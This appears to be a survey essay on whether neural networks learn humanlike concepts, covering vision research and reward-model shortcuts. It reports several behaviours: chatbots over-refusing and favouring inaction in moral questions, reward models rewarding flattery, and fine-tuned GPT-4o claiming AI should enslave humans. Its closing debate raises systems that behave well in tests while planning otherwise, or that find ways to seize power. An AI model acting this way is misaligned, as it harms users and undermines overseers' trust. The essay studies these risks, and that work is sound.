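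Reasoning doesn't always help, because a model can also use it to justify a believable answer. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), models judged arguments under instructions to reason step by step and ignore whether the statements were plausible. They often wrote out what looked like logical steps but still rejected a valid argument because its conclusion was absurd, or accepted an invalid one because its conclusion was true. People do this too, so the failure doesn't show that the models' concept of validity is alien.

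A sharper test would combine several of these designs. Researchers could take the sentence about the doctor and the actor, replace the nouns with invented words so that neither familiarity nor belief could help or mislead the model, and let it reason without a length limit. If the model still labeled "The dax was paid by the fep" as entailing "The dax paid the fep", there would be good reason to think it lacked the concept. If it answered correctly here but failed with familiar nouns, the concept would be present and something else would be overriding it.

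## Training vision models more as brains and children learn

Comparing a trained network with people can show that they differ, but not whether the difference comes from the network's design, its training images or something all neural networks share. To separate these causes, researchers can keep the design and change only the training. If the difference then disappears, it was not inherent to neural networks.

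Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis say that a classifier's odd features come from limited experience. Researchers can partly test that claim by changing how a network is trained or built and checking whether it becomes more humanlike. A failure proves much less than a success, because some other change might have worked. A success can also mislead, as when training on repainted photographs gave a ResNet-50 a high shape bias but left it relying on small patches of texture. Children don't learn from repainted photographs either, so several groups have tried changes modelled on infants' eyesight, the wiring of the brain or the scenes that children actually see.

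### From an infant's eyesight to a training schedule

Newborns see a blurred world with little colour, and they notice only strong contrasts. Lu and colleagues collected measurements of how eyesight develops from birth to age 25 and turned them into a "developmental visual diet" for networks. The network trains on ordinary photographs with sharpness, colour and contrast reduced to match human eyesight at a given age, and this age rises during training.

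The first is blur. On the scale that opticians use, someone with an acuity of 20/600 has to stand 20 feet away to see what a person with normal sight sees from 600. For a picture w pixels wide and an acuity of x, the width of the blur in pixels is

σ = 4 · (20/600) · w / (100 · x)

If the picture is 224 pixels wide, an acuity of 20/600, roughly that of a newborn, gives a blur of about 9 pixels. Normal adult acuity (x = 1) gives only 0.3 pixels.

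The second is a loss of contrast. Any picture can be described as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine stripes. The program measures the power of each wave and deletes those below a threshold:

T = P · β · (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

Here P is the power of the strongest wave, t is the age in months and C is contrast sensitivity, which rises from 0 and reaches 1 in adulthood. The researchers choose β and λ. If β is 0.0001 and C is 0, the program deletes every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power. Once C reaches 1, it deletes nothing.

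The third is a loss of colour. The network's input is a mixture of the grey and coloured pictures, (1 − S) · grey + S · colour, where S rises from 0 to 1.

Training consisted of 300 passes through the photographs. In the strongest version of the diet, each pass aged the simulated eyesight by one month, so it kept improving until the end. The two milder versions aged it by two and four months per pass, so it reached age 25 after 150 and 75 passes respectively.

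Lu and colleagues tested every network on the same sharp, full-colour pictures, so any difference from an ordinary network's answers came from what the network had learned.

### The effect on shape bias

A ResNet-50 trained only on sharp pictures from ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 62.99%. The mildest version of the diet raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.03%. The middle version raised shape bias to 83% but lowered accuracy by about 4.3 points. The strongest version reached a shape bias of 90%, within the human range of 88% for young children to 96% for adults.

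The mildest diet is the most informative of the three because it doubled the network's shape bias without reducing its accuracy. An ordinary network's preference for texture is therefore not necessary for recognising objects well.

The ordinary ResNet-50 in this comparison scored higher than the 22% that Geirhos and colleagues had found, probably in part because Lu and colleagues avoided tight crops, which Hermann and colleagues had identified as a cause of texture bias. Lu and colleagues also reported the median over the 16 categories, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. They cropped the pictures the same way for every network, so cropping can't explain the effect of the diet. The diet also raised shape bias in eight other network designs, in networks trained on ImageNet and in networks that learned without labels.

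Lu and colleagues trained networks on every combination of the three degradations to find out which part of the diet mattered. In this experiment, the network trained on the middle version of the full diet scored 85%, compared with 73% for contrast development alone, 44% for acuity and colour together, and 41% for acuity alone. Each figure comes from a single network, so the difference between 41% and 44% may be due to chance, but the advantage of contrast is much larger.

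This was a surprise because earlier researchers had concentrated on blur. Unlike blur, which removes all fine patterns, the contrast threshold removes weak patterns at every scale. Lu and colleagues suggest that weak coarse patterns contain little except uniform texture, while the strong ones carry most of an object's overall structure. A network that sees only the strong patterns early in training has to learn from that structure.

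The order of the training images also affected the network's shape bias. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the simulated ages, so that images mimicking newborn, adult and childhood vision came in random order, the bias was markedly lower from a simulated age of 20 months onwards.

### Tests that did not guide the choice of settings

One objection is that the diet was designed to raise one score, shape bias. A network that sees less texture in training will probably give fewer texture answers on cue-conflict images, which is enough to raise this score. Lu and colleagues also tried 48 combinations of settings on a smaller collection of photographs and picked three for their accuracy and shape bias. They used these settings on ecoset and ImageNet without further tuning, but measured shape bias with the same cue-conflict images.

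The hidden shapes of IllusionBench are a better check, because they weren't used to make that choice. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with the strongest diet identified the hidden shape in 36.21% of the pictures, about four times as often as an ordinary ResNet-50 and two and a half times as often as one trained on repainted photographs. Because this score is a share of all the pictures, it can't rise just because a network has stopped recognising the scenes, so the diet must have improved the network's ability to use shape.

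The network still missed nearly two thirds of the hidden shapes, which people can usually see. It reported the scene in 20.07% of the pictures, so about 44% of its answers matched neither the shape nor the scene. The mildest diet, which did not reduce accuracy, raised shape recall only to 16.43%, about the same as CLIP's. It improved the cue-conflict score much more than the recognition of hidden shapes.

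The network also beat the vision-language models that Lu and colleagues tested. The researchers write that they told these models to look for the shape, but in the prompt printed in their methods, they only ask for one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels and don't mention a hidden shape. The larger models may therefore have scored low partly because they named the scene, which was a reasonable answer to that prompt.

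The diet also helped with damaged pictures. Lu and colleagues tested 16 kinds of damage, including noise, snow and heavy compression. At high severity, the network trained on the middle diet was about twice as accurate as an ordinary one for noise, blur and weather, and three to four times as accurate for faults such as compression and missing pixels. As blur increased, its accuracy fell in roughly the same way as people's. That result is less surprising than the gains on noise and snow, because blur was part of its training.

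### Attacks smaller than one brightness step

At the largest adversarial perturbation tested, the diet raised accuracy from 17% to 40% against the fast gradient sign method and from 11% to 39% against a stronger attack that takes many small steps.

However, the largest perturbation in both tests was 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Saving the image in such a file would erase the change by rounding each value to the nearest step. The usual limit of 8/255 is about 31 times as large. The diet makes a network less sensitive to tiny changes, but these tests don't show that the network would resist the perturbations that started the debate about concepts.

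Lu and colleagues also count random noise as a kind of adversarial attack, although it isn't optimised to mislead the network. The diet did better than adversarial training on random noise and most kinds of natural damage, and took less than a quarter of the computing time. Adversarial training gave better protection against optimised attacks, but left shape bias well below the human range.

### Blur without the rest of the diet

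The idea for these experiments came partly from studies of children born with cataracts, who often have lasting difficulty judging how the parts of a face are arranged, even after treatment. In *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018) suggested that these children miss the normal period of blurred vision, because their eyesight is already sharper than a newborn's when they first begin to see. In a network trained to recognise faces, starting with blurred pictures produced units that combined information over larger areas and improved performance across a range of resolutions.

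Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019) argued in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima* that the method behind this result was flawed. One reason for caution is that a network trained on both blurred and sharp pictures has an advantage in a test that includes both.

Jang and Tong (2021), in *Convolutional neural networks trained with a developmental sequence of blurry to clear images*, found that face networks trained first on blurry images stayed robust to blur after training moved to clear ones, but object networks did not. As the images became clearer, the object networks relied on increasingly fine detail. Jang and Tong concluded that blurred vision in infancy is not enough to explain why adults can recognise blurred objects.

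Jang and Tong later trained eight networks on equal numbers of pictures at five levels of blur, from none to 8 pixels, throughout training (*Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, 2024). The networks' average shape bias rose to over 60%, still far below people's. They also predicted activity in the early visual areas of people and monkeys better than ordinary networks did, but were no better at predicting the activity of single neurons in the later areas that monkeys use to recognise objects.

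Blur training improved accuracy on many kinds of noise and compression, but not on fog, snow or reduced contrast. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, contrast development helped with most kinds of image damage, including weather, which supports their claim that focusing on blur was a mistake. Blur training gave little protection against adversarial attacks, raising accuracy only from 13.6% to 19.6% at the same perturbation size of 0.001.

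A higher shape bias after blur training may not reflect a humanlike use of shape either. Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, trained networks on an equal mix of sharp and blurred pictures, which then handled blur about as well as people. The researchers also covered alternate squares of each picture with grey, which hides many details but leaves the overall arrangement visible. This had lowered people's accuracy only slightly in earlier work, but it lowered the networks' accuracy much more, and blur training didn't help.

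In their most revealing experiment, they left blurred pictures of some categories out of the training set. If a network had learned what blur does to objects in general, it should recognise a blurred truck after training on only sharp trucks and blurred pictures of other things. When blurred pictures of one of the 16 categories were left out, accuracy on them was 19%, against 78% for blurred pictures of the other categories. With eight categories left out, it was 5%, slightly below the 6.25% expected from guessing.

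A likely reason for the 5% is that blur had become a cue. In that training set, a blurred picture never belonged to one of the eight categories, so a network could learn to rule them all out whenever it detected blur. This would be a shortcut, like using grass to recognise cows. Good performance on blurred pictures can therefore come from familiarity with how each category looks when blurred, without much understanding of how blur changes the way things look.

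Lu and colleagues found that going from poor to good vision during training helped, while the blur studies found that networks trained in that order on objects gained little. These results may be consistent, because Lu and colleagues' network also gained little from acuity development alone. The natural order helped in the full diet, which also includes contrast.

### Copying the brain's wiring

Other researchers change the network itself. In 2020, Dapello and colleagues introduced VOneNet, whose first stage imitates the primary visual cortex, the first part of the brain's outer layer to process what the eyes see. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes this stage as a bank of filters that respond to stripes of particular widths and directions. The designers based the filters' properties on measurements of real cells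 and added random variation like that of neurons. Training adjusts only the layers after this stage.

The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) calls the resulting gain in resistance to adversarial perturbations remarkable. It also reports that removing the filters for fine stripes made networks easier to attack but better at handling blur, so the front end does not improve every kind of robustness at once. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) argues that the benefit depends on how closely the filters resemble the real cells.

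VOneNet's front end narrows the gap with human vision in resistance to attacks, but it seems to do much less for the use of shape. When Yoshihara and colleagues added it to their blur-trained networks, the results on cue-conflict images and half-covered pictures hardly changed.

In the brain, neighbouring cells tend to respond to similar things. Topographic networks copy this property through an extra term in the loss that encourages neighbouring units to do the same. *Beyond topography* (2025) reports that this makes convolutional networks more robust and changes their internal representations. Greater robustness alone doesn't show that the new representations are humanlike, since Feather and colleagues found that more robust networks did not reliably have metamers that people could recognise.

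Researchers can also train networks directly on brain activity. The 2024 survey describes a network that learned to classify ImageNet photographs while also learning to predict recordings from a macaque's primary visual cortex. The network tended to focus on the important regions of a picture and ignore irrelevant perturbations. If the recordings caused this improvement, the brain's responses contain useful information that ImageNet's labels lack.

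### Training on human judgements

Researchers can also train networks on people's judgements. In 2022, Fel and colleagues collected maps of the parts of each picture that helped people recognise the object, and penalised a network for relying on different parts. In 2025, Muttenthaler and colleagues used people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures to change how networks represent similarity.

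Both groups' networks came closer to the human judgements, but they were trained to do so. Fel and colleagues' networks also classified photographs more accurately, and Muttenthaler and colleagues' learned new categories better from few examples. These improvements are better evidence, because they suggest that the human judgements contained something generally useful. Neither kind of judgement involves image changes too small for people to see, so these results don't show whether the networks would resist such changes.

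Networks trained on human judgements, like those trained on captions, are weaker evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis because they do not form their concepts independently of people. The developmental diet is better evidence for convergence because people supplied only the category labels and the measurements of eyesight.

### Learning from a child's camera

Photograph collections also differ from what children see. SAYCam, a set of recordings from cameras worn by three children between about 6 and 32 months old, lets researchers train networks on something closer to a child's experience.

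*Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) trained networks on these recordings without labels. The frozen networks' features let a simple classifier tell apart common objects in the child's surroundings and recognise new examples after seeing only a handful of labelled ones. Orhan and Lake's larger study, *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023), concluded that generic networks can learn broadly useful visual features from such recordings without built-in knowledge of objects.

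Motion helps as well. In *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, Orhan, Wang and Lake (2024) found that networks trained on one child's video learned more accurate and more robust representations of objects than networks trained on still pictures from the same recordings. Vong and colleagues (2024) also used speech, training a network to match the words recorded by one child's camera with what was in view at the time. The network learned to pick out the right picture for many everyday words.

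So one child's recordings contain enough information to learn many ordinary categories. But a network could represent an object's shape and still give more weight to something else, as with the Waterbirds networks. We also can't tell from these results whether the networks have humanlike shape bias or resist perturbations.

Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested shape directly in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, training four combinations of network design and learning method on one child's recordings. For the first 30% of training, the pictures went from blurred to sharp and from nearly grey to full colour. Throughout training, the networks also learned to represent neighbouring video frames similarly. Together, these changes improved recognition of the child's own objects over standard training for all four combinations, although for one only from 54.6% to 55.1%. The largest gains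 were from 52.6% to 59.9% for one ResNet and from 54.9% to 63.0% for another.

The order of the training stages mattered here too. In a separate experiment with videos of single objects, the error score on damaged pictures was 84.8 when colour increased over training, 87.3 when the researchers shuffled the stages and 94.1 when they reversed them.

Cai and colleagues' figures don't support their description of the resulting shape biases as humanlike. The networks scored between 19% and 45% on cue-conflict images, and their gains over standard training ranged from almost nothing to about 9 points. These scores can't be compared directly with people's 96%, because Cai and colleagues used only three categories and a different formula. On black silhouettes, where guessing would be right a third of the time, one network improved from 51.1% to 62.2%, but another fell from 54.4% to 41.1%.

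These small gains fit Lu and colleagues' finding that blur and colour do little to increase shape bias without contrast, and Cai and colleagues left contrast out. Lu and colleagues propose combining their diet with recordings from cameras worn by children, so that a network would train on the scenes a child sees at the clarity the child sees them.

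## Whether the visual findings reach abstract and evaluative concepts

People who warn about alien concepts in AI systems are usually more concerned with concepts such as honesty and harm than with visual categories such as pandas, because honesty and harm would have to guide a system's conduct. They can argue by analogy that, since image classifiers agree with people on ordinary photographs but disagree with them on other images, language models have probably learned concepts of honesty and harm that match ours in ordinary conversation but not beyond it.

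That conclusion could mean several things, and the evidence for each is different:

- A model may lack the concept, as BERT seemed to lack a concept of entailment.
- It may have the concept but act on something else, as CLIP did when a written word outweighed an apple it could recognise.
- It may judge every case that anyone has tried correctly and still make errors that only a deliberate search would find, like the network that sorted 20 million points on two spheres without a mistake.

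### How far the analogy holds

Like image classifiers, language models learn from examples, and examples only determine how a concept applies to similar cases. If people label thousands of answers as honest or dishonest, and the honest ones happen to sound more confident, a rule about confidence may fit the labels nearly as well as a rule about honesty. The weakness also appears outside image recognition. A comment under *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Davis, 2024) points out that KataGo, a program that learned Go mainly by playing against itself, is also vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

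The main reason to doubt the analogy is that text already uses human concepts. A story about a betrayal often contains the word "betrayal" and describes characters reacting as people do, whereas a photograph of a dog contains only colour values and a person has to add the word "dog". *Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values?*, a short forum post, argues that a model could hardly predict the whole internet's text without learning concepts like betrayal and fairness. It compares them to trees, which are so common that any good predictor of the world needs a concept of them. The post grants that fairness is not well defined, but claims that models learn a version about as fuzzy as ours. It cites no experiments to support this.

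In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasts training a language model with evolution. Natural selection could not have made early humans care about genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. A language model learns what people mean by "helpful" and "honest" from ordinary text, so it already has those concepts when its developers start to shape its conduct.

Words also have no direct counterpart to imperceptible pixel noise, because a colour value can change by one step in 255 but a word can't change by such a small amount. This makes attacks on text easier to notice, but it doesn't rule them out. A model turns each word into a list of numbers, so an attacker can use the gradient to find how changing those numbers would affect the output, then look for real words that have a similar effect. The result is often visible gibberish, but like the smudges on a legible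 digit, it can still count as adversarial if people consider it irrelevant.

### Values as reflective concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thinks values are among the concepts machines are least likely to share with us. He gave his reasons in a reply to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, in which Wentworth guessed that they disagreed mostly about the natural abstraction hypothesis. If the hypothesis fails badly, Wentworth wrote, it may be impossible to translate human concepts faithfully into an AI's internal terms at a manageable length, and even an instruction to "do what I mean" could not work. Wentworth put the chance that Yudkowsky is right about this at 10% to 20%.

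Yudkowsky answered that he expects some agreement on concepts that only help to predict nature, such as electrons. He expects less on concepts about what one can do with things, and least on "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that has them. For example, we call an argument "easy to understand" based on how much effort it takes us, and an AI with nothing like effort might not have the category at all. On this view, human values are heavily reflective, because many of them concern our own pleasure and pain, or control over our own future.

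A commenter replied that what goes on inside people matters for predicting them. A system that predicts what we say and do would therefore benefit from representing what we value, whether or not it values the same things. This seems right for language models in particular, because people wrote nearly everything these models learn from. The reply does less to address Yudkowsky's other worry, which he thought accounted for more of the disagreement. He doubts that current training can reliably make an AI pursue any goal its builders intend, even if the AI represents that goal well.

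### Insecure code and broadly bad conduct

The best-known experimental sign of a general evaluative representation was an unexpected result of narrow training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to coding, about a fifth of the model's answers were then plainly bad, including claims that AI should enslave humans and advice that could injure the person asking.

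The code contained nothing about enslaving anyone. If the model had stored insecure code, dangerous advice and contempt for people as unrelated things, training on insecure code should not have produced the other two. People also group these together as conduct that harms or betrays someone. A control experiment strengthens this interpretation. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the broad misconduct did not appear. The code was just as insecure, so the model must have been responding to something like the assistant's intentions.

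The model may instead have learned to imitate a type of author. Internet text contains many malicious characters, and someone who sabotages code is more likely than most to hold vicious views. In that case the model represents a kind of person rather than badness itself. But it would still need a fairly humanlike grasp of which acts tend to go together in such a person.

The experiment tests only flagrant cases. It shows that the model connects sabotage with cruelty, but doesn't show whether it draws the line between tact and dishonesty where we would. It also shows that having a concept doesn't guarantee acting well, because a few thousand examples were enough to make the model use the concept to behave badly. Carlsmith points out that researchers who look inside models often find representations that people can recognise, but are also more likely to notice and report those than ones that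 make no sense to them.

### Moral verdicts that change with the wording

Rewording a moral question without changing the underlying choice is probably the closest equivalent in text to an image perturbation that people ignore. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 on pairs of questions reworded in this way. In one example, someone is on an important call when a roommate has a serious problem. The question in one version is whether they should leave the call to help, and in the other whether they should stay on the call. A respondent who would leave in 60% of such cases should answer "yes" to the first version 60% of the time and to the second 40% of the time.

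The models tended to answer "no" to both. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, this yes-no bias averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models. The models showed the bias again in an experiment with everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, but people did not.

The models also favoured inaction. People share this bias to some extent, and often judge harm caused by acting more severely than the same harm caused by standing by. But in questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required them to act. The models chose it about half the time when it required action, and 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. If GPT-4o's concept of a duty to help produced both answers, it would be a strange one, because the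 duty would be much weaker whenever fulfilling it required a change of plan.

A further experiment suggests that the biases came from chatbot training rather than from learning from text in general. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot had both biases, while the version trained only to predict text and the version trained on data from psychology experiments had neither. Chatbot training may have this effect because "no" and "leave things as they are" are usually the safer replies to a stranger's moral question.

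A habit of this kind would mean that the model has the concept but fails to act on it. Researchers could check for this by describing two courses of action and asking the model to pick one, so that it doesn't have to answer "yes" or "no". But Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that moral choices could change when the options were called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They conclude that earlier claims about the moral views of language models, including claims of agreement with people, do not hold up. The same caution applies to claims of disagreement. All the models in the first study date from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent.

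### Shortcuts in reward models

Much of a chatbot's conduct comes from a second model that judges its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices:

P(people prefer answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If one answer scores one point higher than another, the predicted chance that a person will prefer it is 73%, and with a three-point lead it is 95%. Developers then train the chatbot, called the policy, to give answers that score highly. A reward model is therefore close to a classifier for "good answer", and researchers can test it for shortcuts as they test image classifiers for reliance on backgrounds.

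In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers, exaggerating one feature at a time. To add jargon, for example, it turned a plain remark about exercise and blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models. For jargon and for vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the majority's on more than half of the pairs.

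The other features show that a strong preference is not necessarily a shortcut, because people may share it. Reward models chose answers laid out as lists 89.5% of the time, but people usually liked the lists too, and the models disagreed with people on only about 15% of pairs. The reward models also roughly matched people on flattery, but three commercial language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

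Some of these shortcuts were present in the training data. When only one of two answers used a list, the people who labelled the data preferred the one with the list 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. In the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's choices but −0.12 with people's choices. So the reward model preferred worse answers because of cues that went with slightly better ones in ordinary data. This is the same mistake as relying on water to recognise a waterbird. Further training on pairs that penalised the exaggerated features reduced the model's disagreement with people only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

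Newer reward models have some of the same faults. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, took questions that each of five reward models could answer correctly, and added a suggestion from the user. The table shows how often the reward model then favoured the suggested answer:

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
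| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

The DeBERTa result probably doesn't show flattery. The model favoured right and wrong suggestions about equally often, and was less accurate with a correct suggestion than with none. It may have originally got many of these questions right by luck. AllenAI-Llama-8B is a clearer case of flattery. On questions it could answer alone, it accepted right suggestions nearly always and wrong ones more than half the time.

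The same reward models penalised expressions of uncertainty. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. They also scored unhedged wrong answers above hedged ones. This fits poorly with a human concept of honesty, in which admitting uncertainty earns some credit.

The older model favoured long answers, and developers seem to have replaced this shortcut with its opposite. Several newer models, trained on data chosen to remove that preference, marked down correct answers for being wordy and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer.

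### Which shortcuts come apart from the judgment of quality

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the biases from inside the reward models. They averaged a model's activity over long answers, subtracted its average over short ones, and scaled the difference to length 1 to get a direction p. They then replaced each activity h with

h − (p · h) p

which removes everything that lies along p. This reduced the bias for length, and the same method worked for expressions of doubt and, in most of the models, for the position of an answer in a list. Average accuracy on a general test fell by less than one percentage point. For these cues, the reward model had a serviceable judgment of quality and gave something else too much weight, like the Waterbirds networks that could recognise the bird.

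Agreement with the user was different, because anything that reduced agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or did some other damage. This makes sense, since users are often right and agreeing with a correct statement is part of a good answer. A reward model that doesn't distinguish "the user said it" from "it is true" has a cruder concept of a correct answer than people do, at least when they think carefully.

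Telling the judge what to value may not be enough either. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) had the language model Gemma choose between answers using Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. The researchers then fitted a reward model to those choices, using named features so that they could see how much each one counted. Sycophancy still counted in an answer's favour. They could prevent this by forbidding positive weights on features they considered undesirable, but someone has to identify the bias first.

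None of this establishes that the models have a nonhuman concept of a good answer, because people share some of the faults. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier evidence that agreement with a user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which answer people prefer. A reward model that learned to favour flattery would then have correctly learned what people prefer. People often disapprove of flattery on reflection but reward it in practice, so a system trained on their choices may match their behaviour while violating their principles. The models' preference for vague answers and jargon is better evidence of a difference, since people rejected those answers in direct comparisons.

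### What happens under optimisation

A small bias in a reward model can become a large one in the chatbot it trains. Fein and colleagues had reward models choose the best of 64 answers to the same question and found an average absolute correlation of 0.10 between an answer's length and its score. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 64 lies about 2.35 standard deviations above the mean. Its length is then about 0.10 × 2.35, or 0.24 standard deviations from the average, which few users would notice. This selection can only choose among answers the chatbot already writes, but reinforcement learning changes the chatbot, so the next batch of answers starts out longer and the pressure continues. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2024 finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that this kind of training greatly amplified a slight preference for length in the data. It adds that correcting one bias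 can redirect the pressure to others, such as flattery or a confident tone.

Error in a score does not by itself make optimising that score harmful. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with mean 0 and the same spread. Among answers with a score of 4, quality and error each average 2. Half of the apparent gain is false, but quality still rises with the score. For quality to fall, the errors have to behave worse at the extremes than on ordinary answers.

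In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller ones on its labels. As they optimised answers against a small model, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. Because the large model was itself a network, the experiment shows that a learned copy can diverge from its original when answers are optimised against the copy, but not that the copy's errors are of a kind no person would make.

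### Squiggles

Yudkowsky had predicted something like this in 2018, in a comment that Davis quotes. He expected any concept learned by gradient descent from human labels to contain "weird squiggles" of the kind that adversarial examples expose. These are inputs that look typical of the training data by the network's own standards but break the intended labelling, and he thought a powerful enough intelligence could find them. He also wrote, "You cannot iron out the squiggles just by using more computing power", at least not with any amount the universe could supply.

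Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop learning from human feedback, replied that the most reasonable guess was simply that classifying *every* small variation of a natural image correctly takes a bigger network, and so more data, than classifying most of them correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work with a big enough network and enough data, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict that it wouldn't.

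Davis, who says he is not an expert, thinks later work favours Christiano, mainly because the perturbations that fool adversarially trained networks also change what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling formula partly supports both Christiano and Yudkowsky. It predicts that robustness on small images can reach roughly the human level, as Christiano would expect, but only with an impractical amount of computation. Because that amount is finite, the formula doesn't confirm Yudkowsky's stronger claim, but it is far from showing that the squiggles will go away by themselves.

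Commenters under Davis's post disagreed about what scale had achieved. One said that large models had lost the bias towards texture, and that this was to be expected when two systems learn the same thing from more data. Another asked whether this was due to scale or to researchers working towards a known benchmark, and whether the models also matched people's judgements outside their training data. The second commenter added that fixing a learned concept of value would be little comfort if it happened ten years after the first very powerful systems. The later tests of shape support some of this caution, since models with a humanlike score for shape bias did not always use shape as people do.

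Adversarial training is also harder to apply to values than to pictures. It needs a limit on the attacker's changes, such as 8/255 per colour value, and it assumes that every picture within that limit keeps its label. One commenter pointed out that neither condition holds for a system that searches for ways to change the world, because the search has no such limit and a situation close to a good one may be bad. For example, adding "not" to a promise reverses it. Another commenter suspected that no classifier could be robust on categories such as "profitable business plan", because a tiny change to a plan can decide its outcome, which makes the category's boundary too intricate. The reply was that an intricate boundary can still be learnable and that the problem is with the tools.

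The remaining source of labels is people, but asking them is slow, and they may also be fooled by adversarial examples. If a situation could be optimised to persuade us that something terrible was good, we could not rely on our approval to judge it. Nobody knows how common such cases are, but people's liking for flattery suggests that they could arise in ordinary life.

On one view, robust vision is a small version of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In both, we try to pass on a skill that we have but can't write down, and we succeed on nearly all the cases we think to test. The remaining failures can be too rare for random testing to find, yet numerous enough that a deliberate search finds one at once. Vision is a sensible place to try out methods because researchers can at least agree on what a picture shows. It is less useful for predicting how alignment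 will go, because the two problems differ. A language model can learn from human explanations of what harm is, while an ordinary image classifier can't learn from explanations of what a cat is. But people defending a model's values against attack can't rely on a limit to how much the input changes, as they can when an attacker may only alter pixels slightly.

### Reliable without being humanlike

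Carlsmith thinks much of this debate sets the wrong standard. His essay, written in a personal capacity shortly before he joined Anthropic, answers Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that AI systems will have alien motives and that a superintelligence with such motives would be fatal. Carlsmith finds it plausible that motives learned by current methods will be alien in some respects, but denies that disaster follows. Image models sort pictures in somewhat nonhuman ways and can still be reliable enough for practical use, and the same might be true of an AI that follows instructions.

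He imagines one system that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different property that led to the same behaviour throughout training. If honesty keeps the first system from seizing power, schmonesty may well do the same for the second, because it only has to agree with honesty in the dangerous situations the system actually meets. Similarly, two people can disagree about whether some far-fetched case counts as lying and still trust each other in business.

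How precise a concept needs to be depends on how it is used. Recognising a cat in an unfamiliar photograph takes a less exact concept than producing the most catlike image possible, because maximising selects for the concept's errors. Carlsmith accepts that a system which remade the world to maximise a slightly wrong value could destroy everything we care about. He instead wants systems that use a concept of honesty to reject dishonest actions, then choose among the rest on other grounds.

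The comparison with image models depends on how well those models have performed, and Carlsmith says he is not an expert on that evidence. Their record is mixed even without adversarial attacks, as with the pneumonia detector that did much worse at new hospitals. Carlsmith grants that a system capable of destroying the world must meet a far higher standard than an image model.

A filter can also fail when a system searches through many plans. Suppose the filter wrongly passes one harmful plan in a million. A system that considers a hundred harmful plans has about a 0.01% chance of finding one that passes, but a system that considers ten million should find about ten. If those plans serve its goal better than the harmless plans do, it will tend to choose them. Carlsmith discusses a version of this problem in which a system that is not allowed to lie finds a way to take power without lying.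 He notes that the problem would arise even if the system's concept of honesty were exactly ours. His answer is partly to limit what a system can do, so that few harmful plans are open to it.

He also worries that alien motives make it harder to predict how a system will act in new situations, and that they are one reason a system might behave well in tests while planning to do otherwise later. He calls it extremely dangerous to depend on such motives to restrain systems smarter than we are. He hopes that AI systems of intermediate ability, which follow instructions about as well as those of 2025 did, could help researchers find a way to build their successors without taking that risk.
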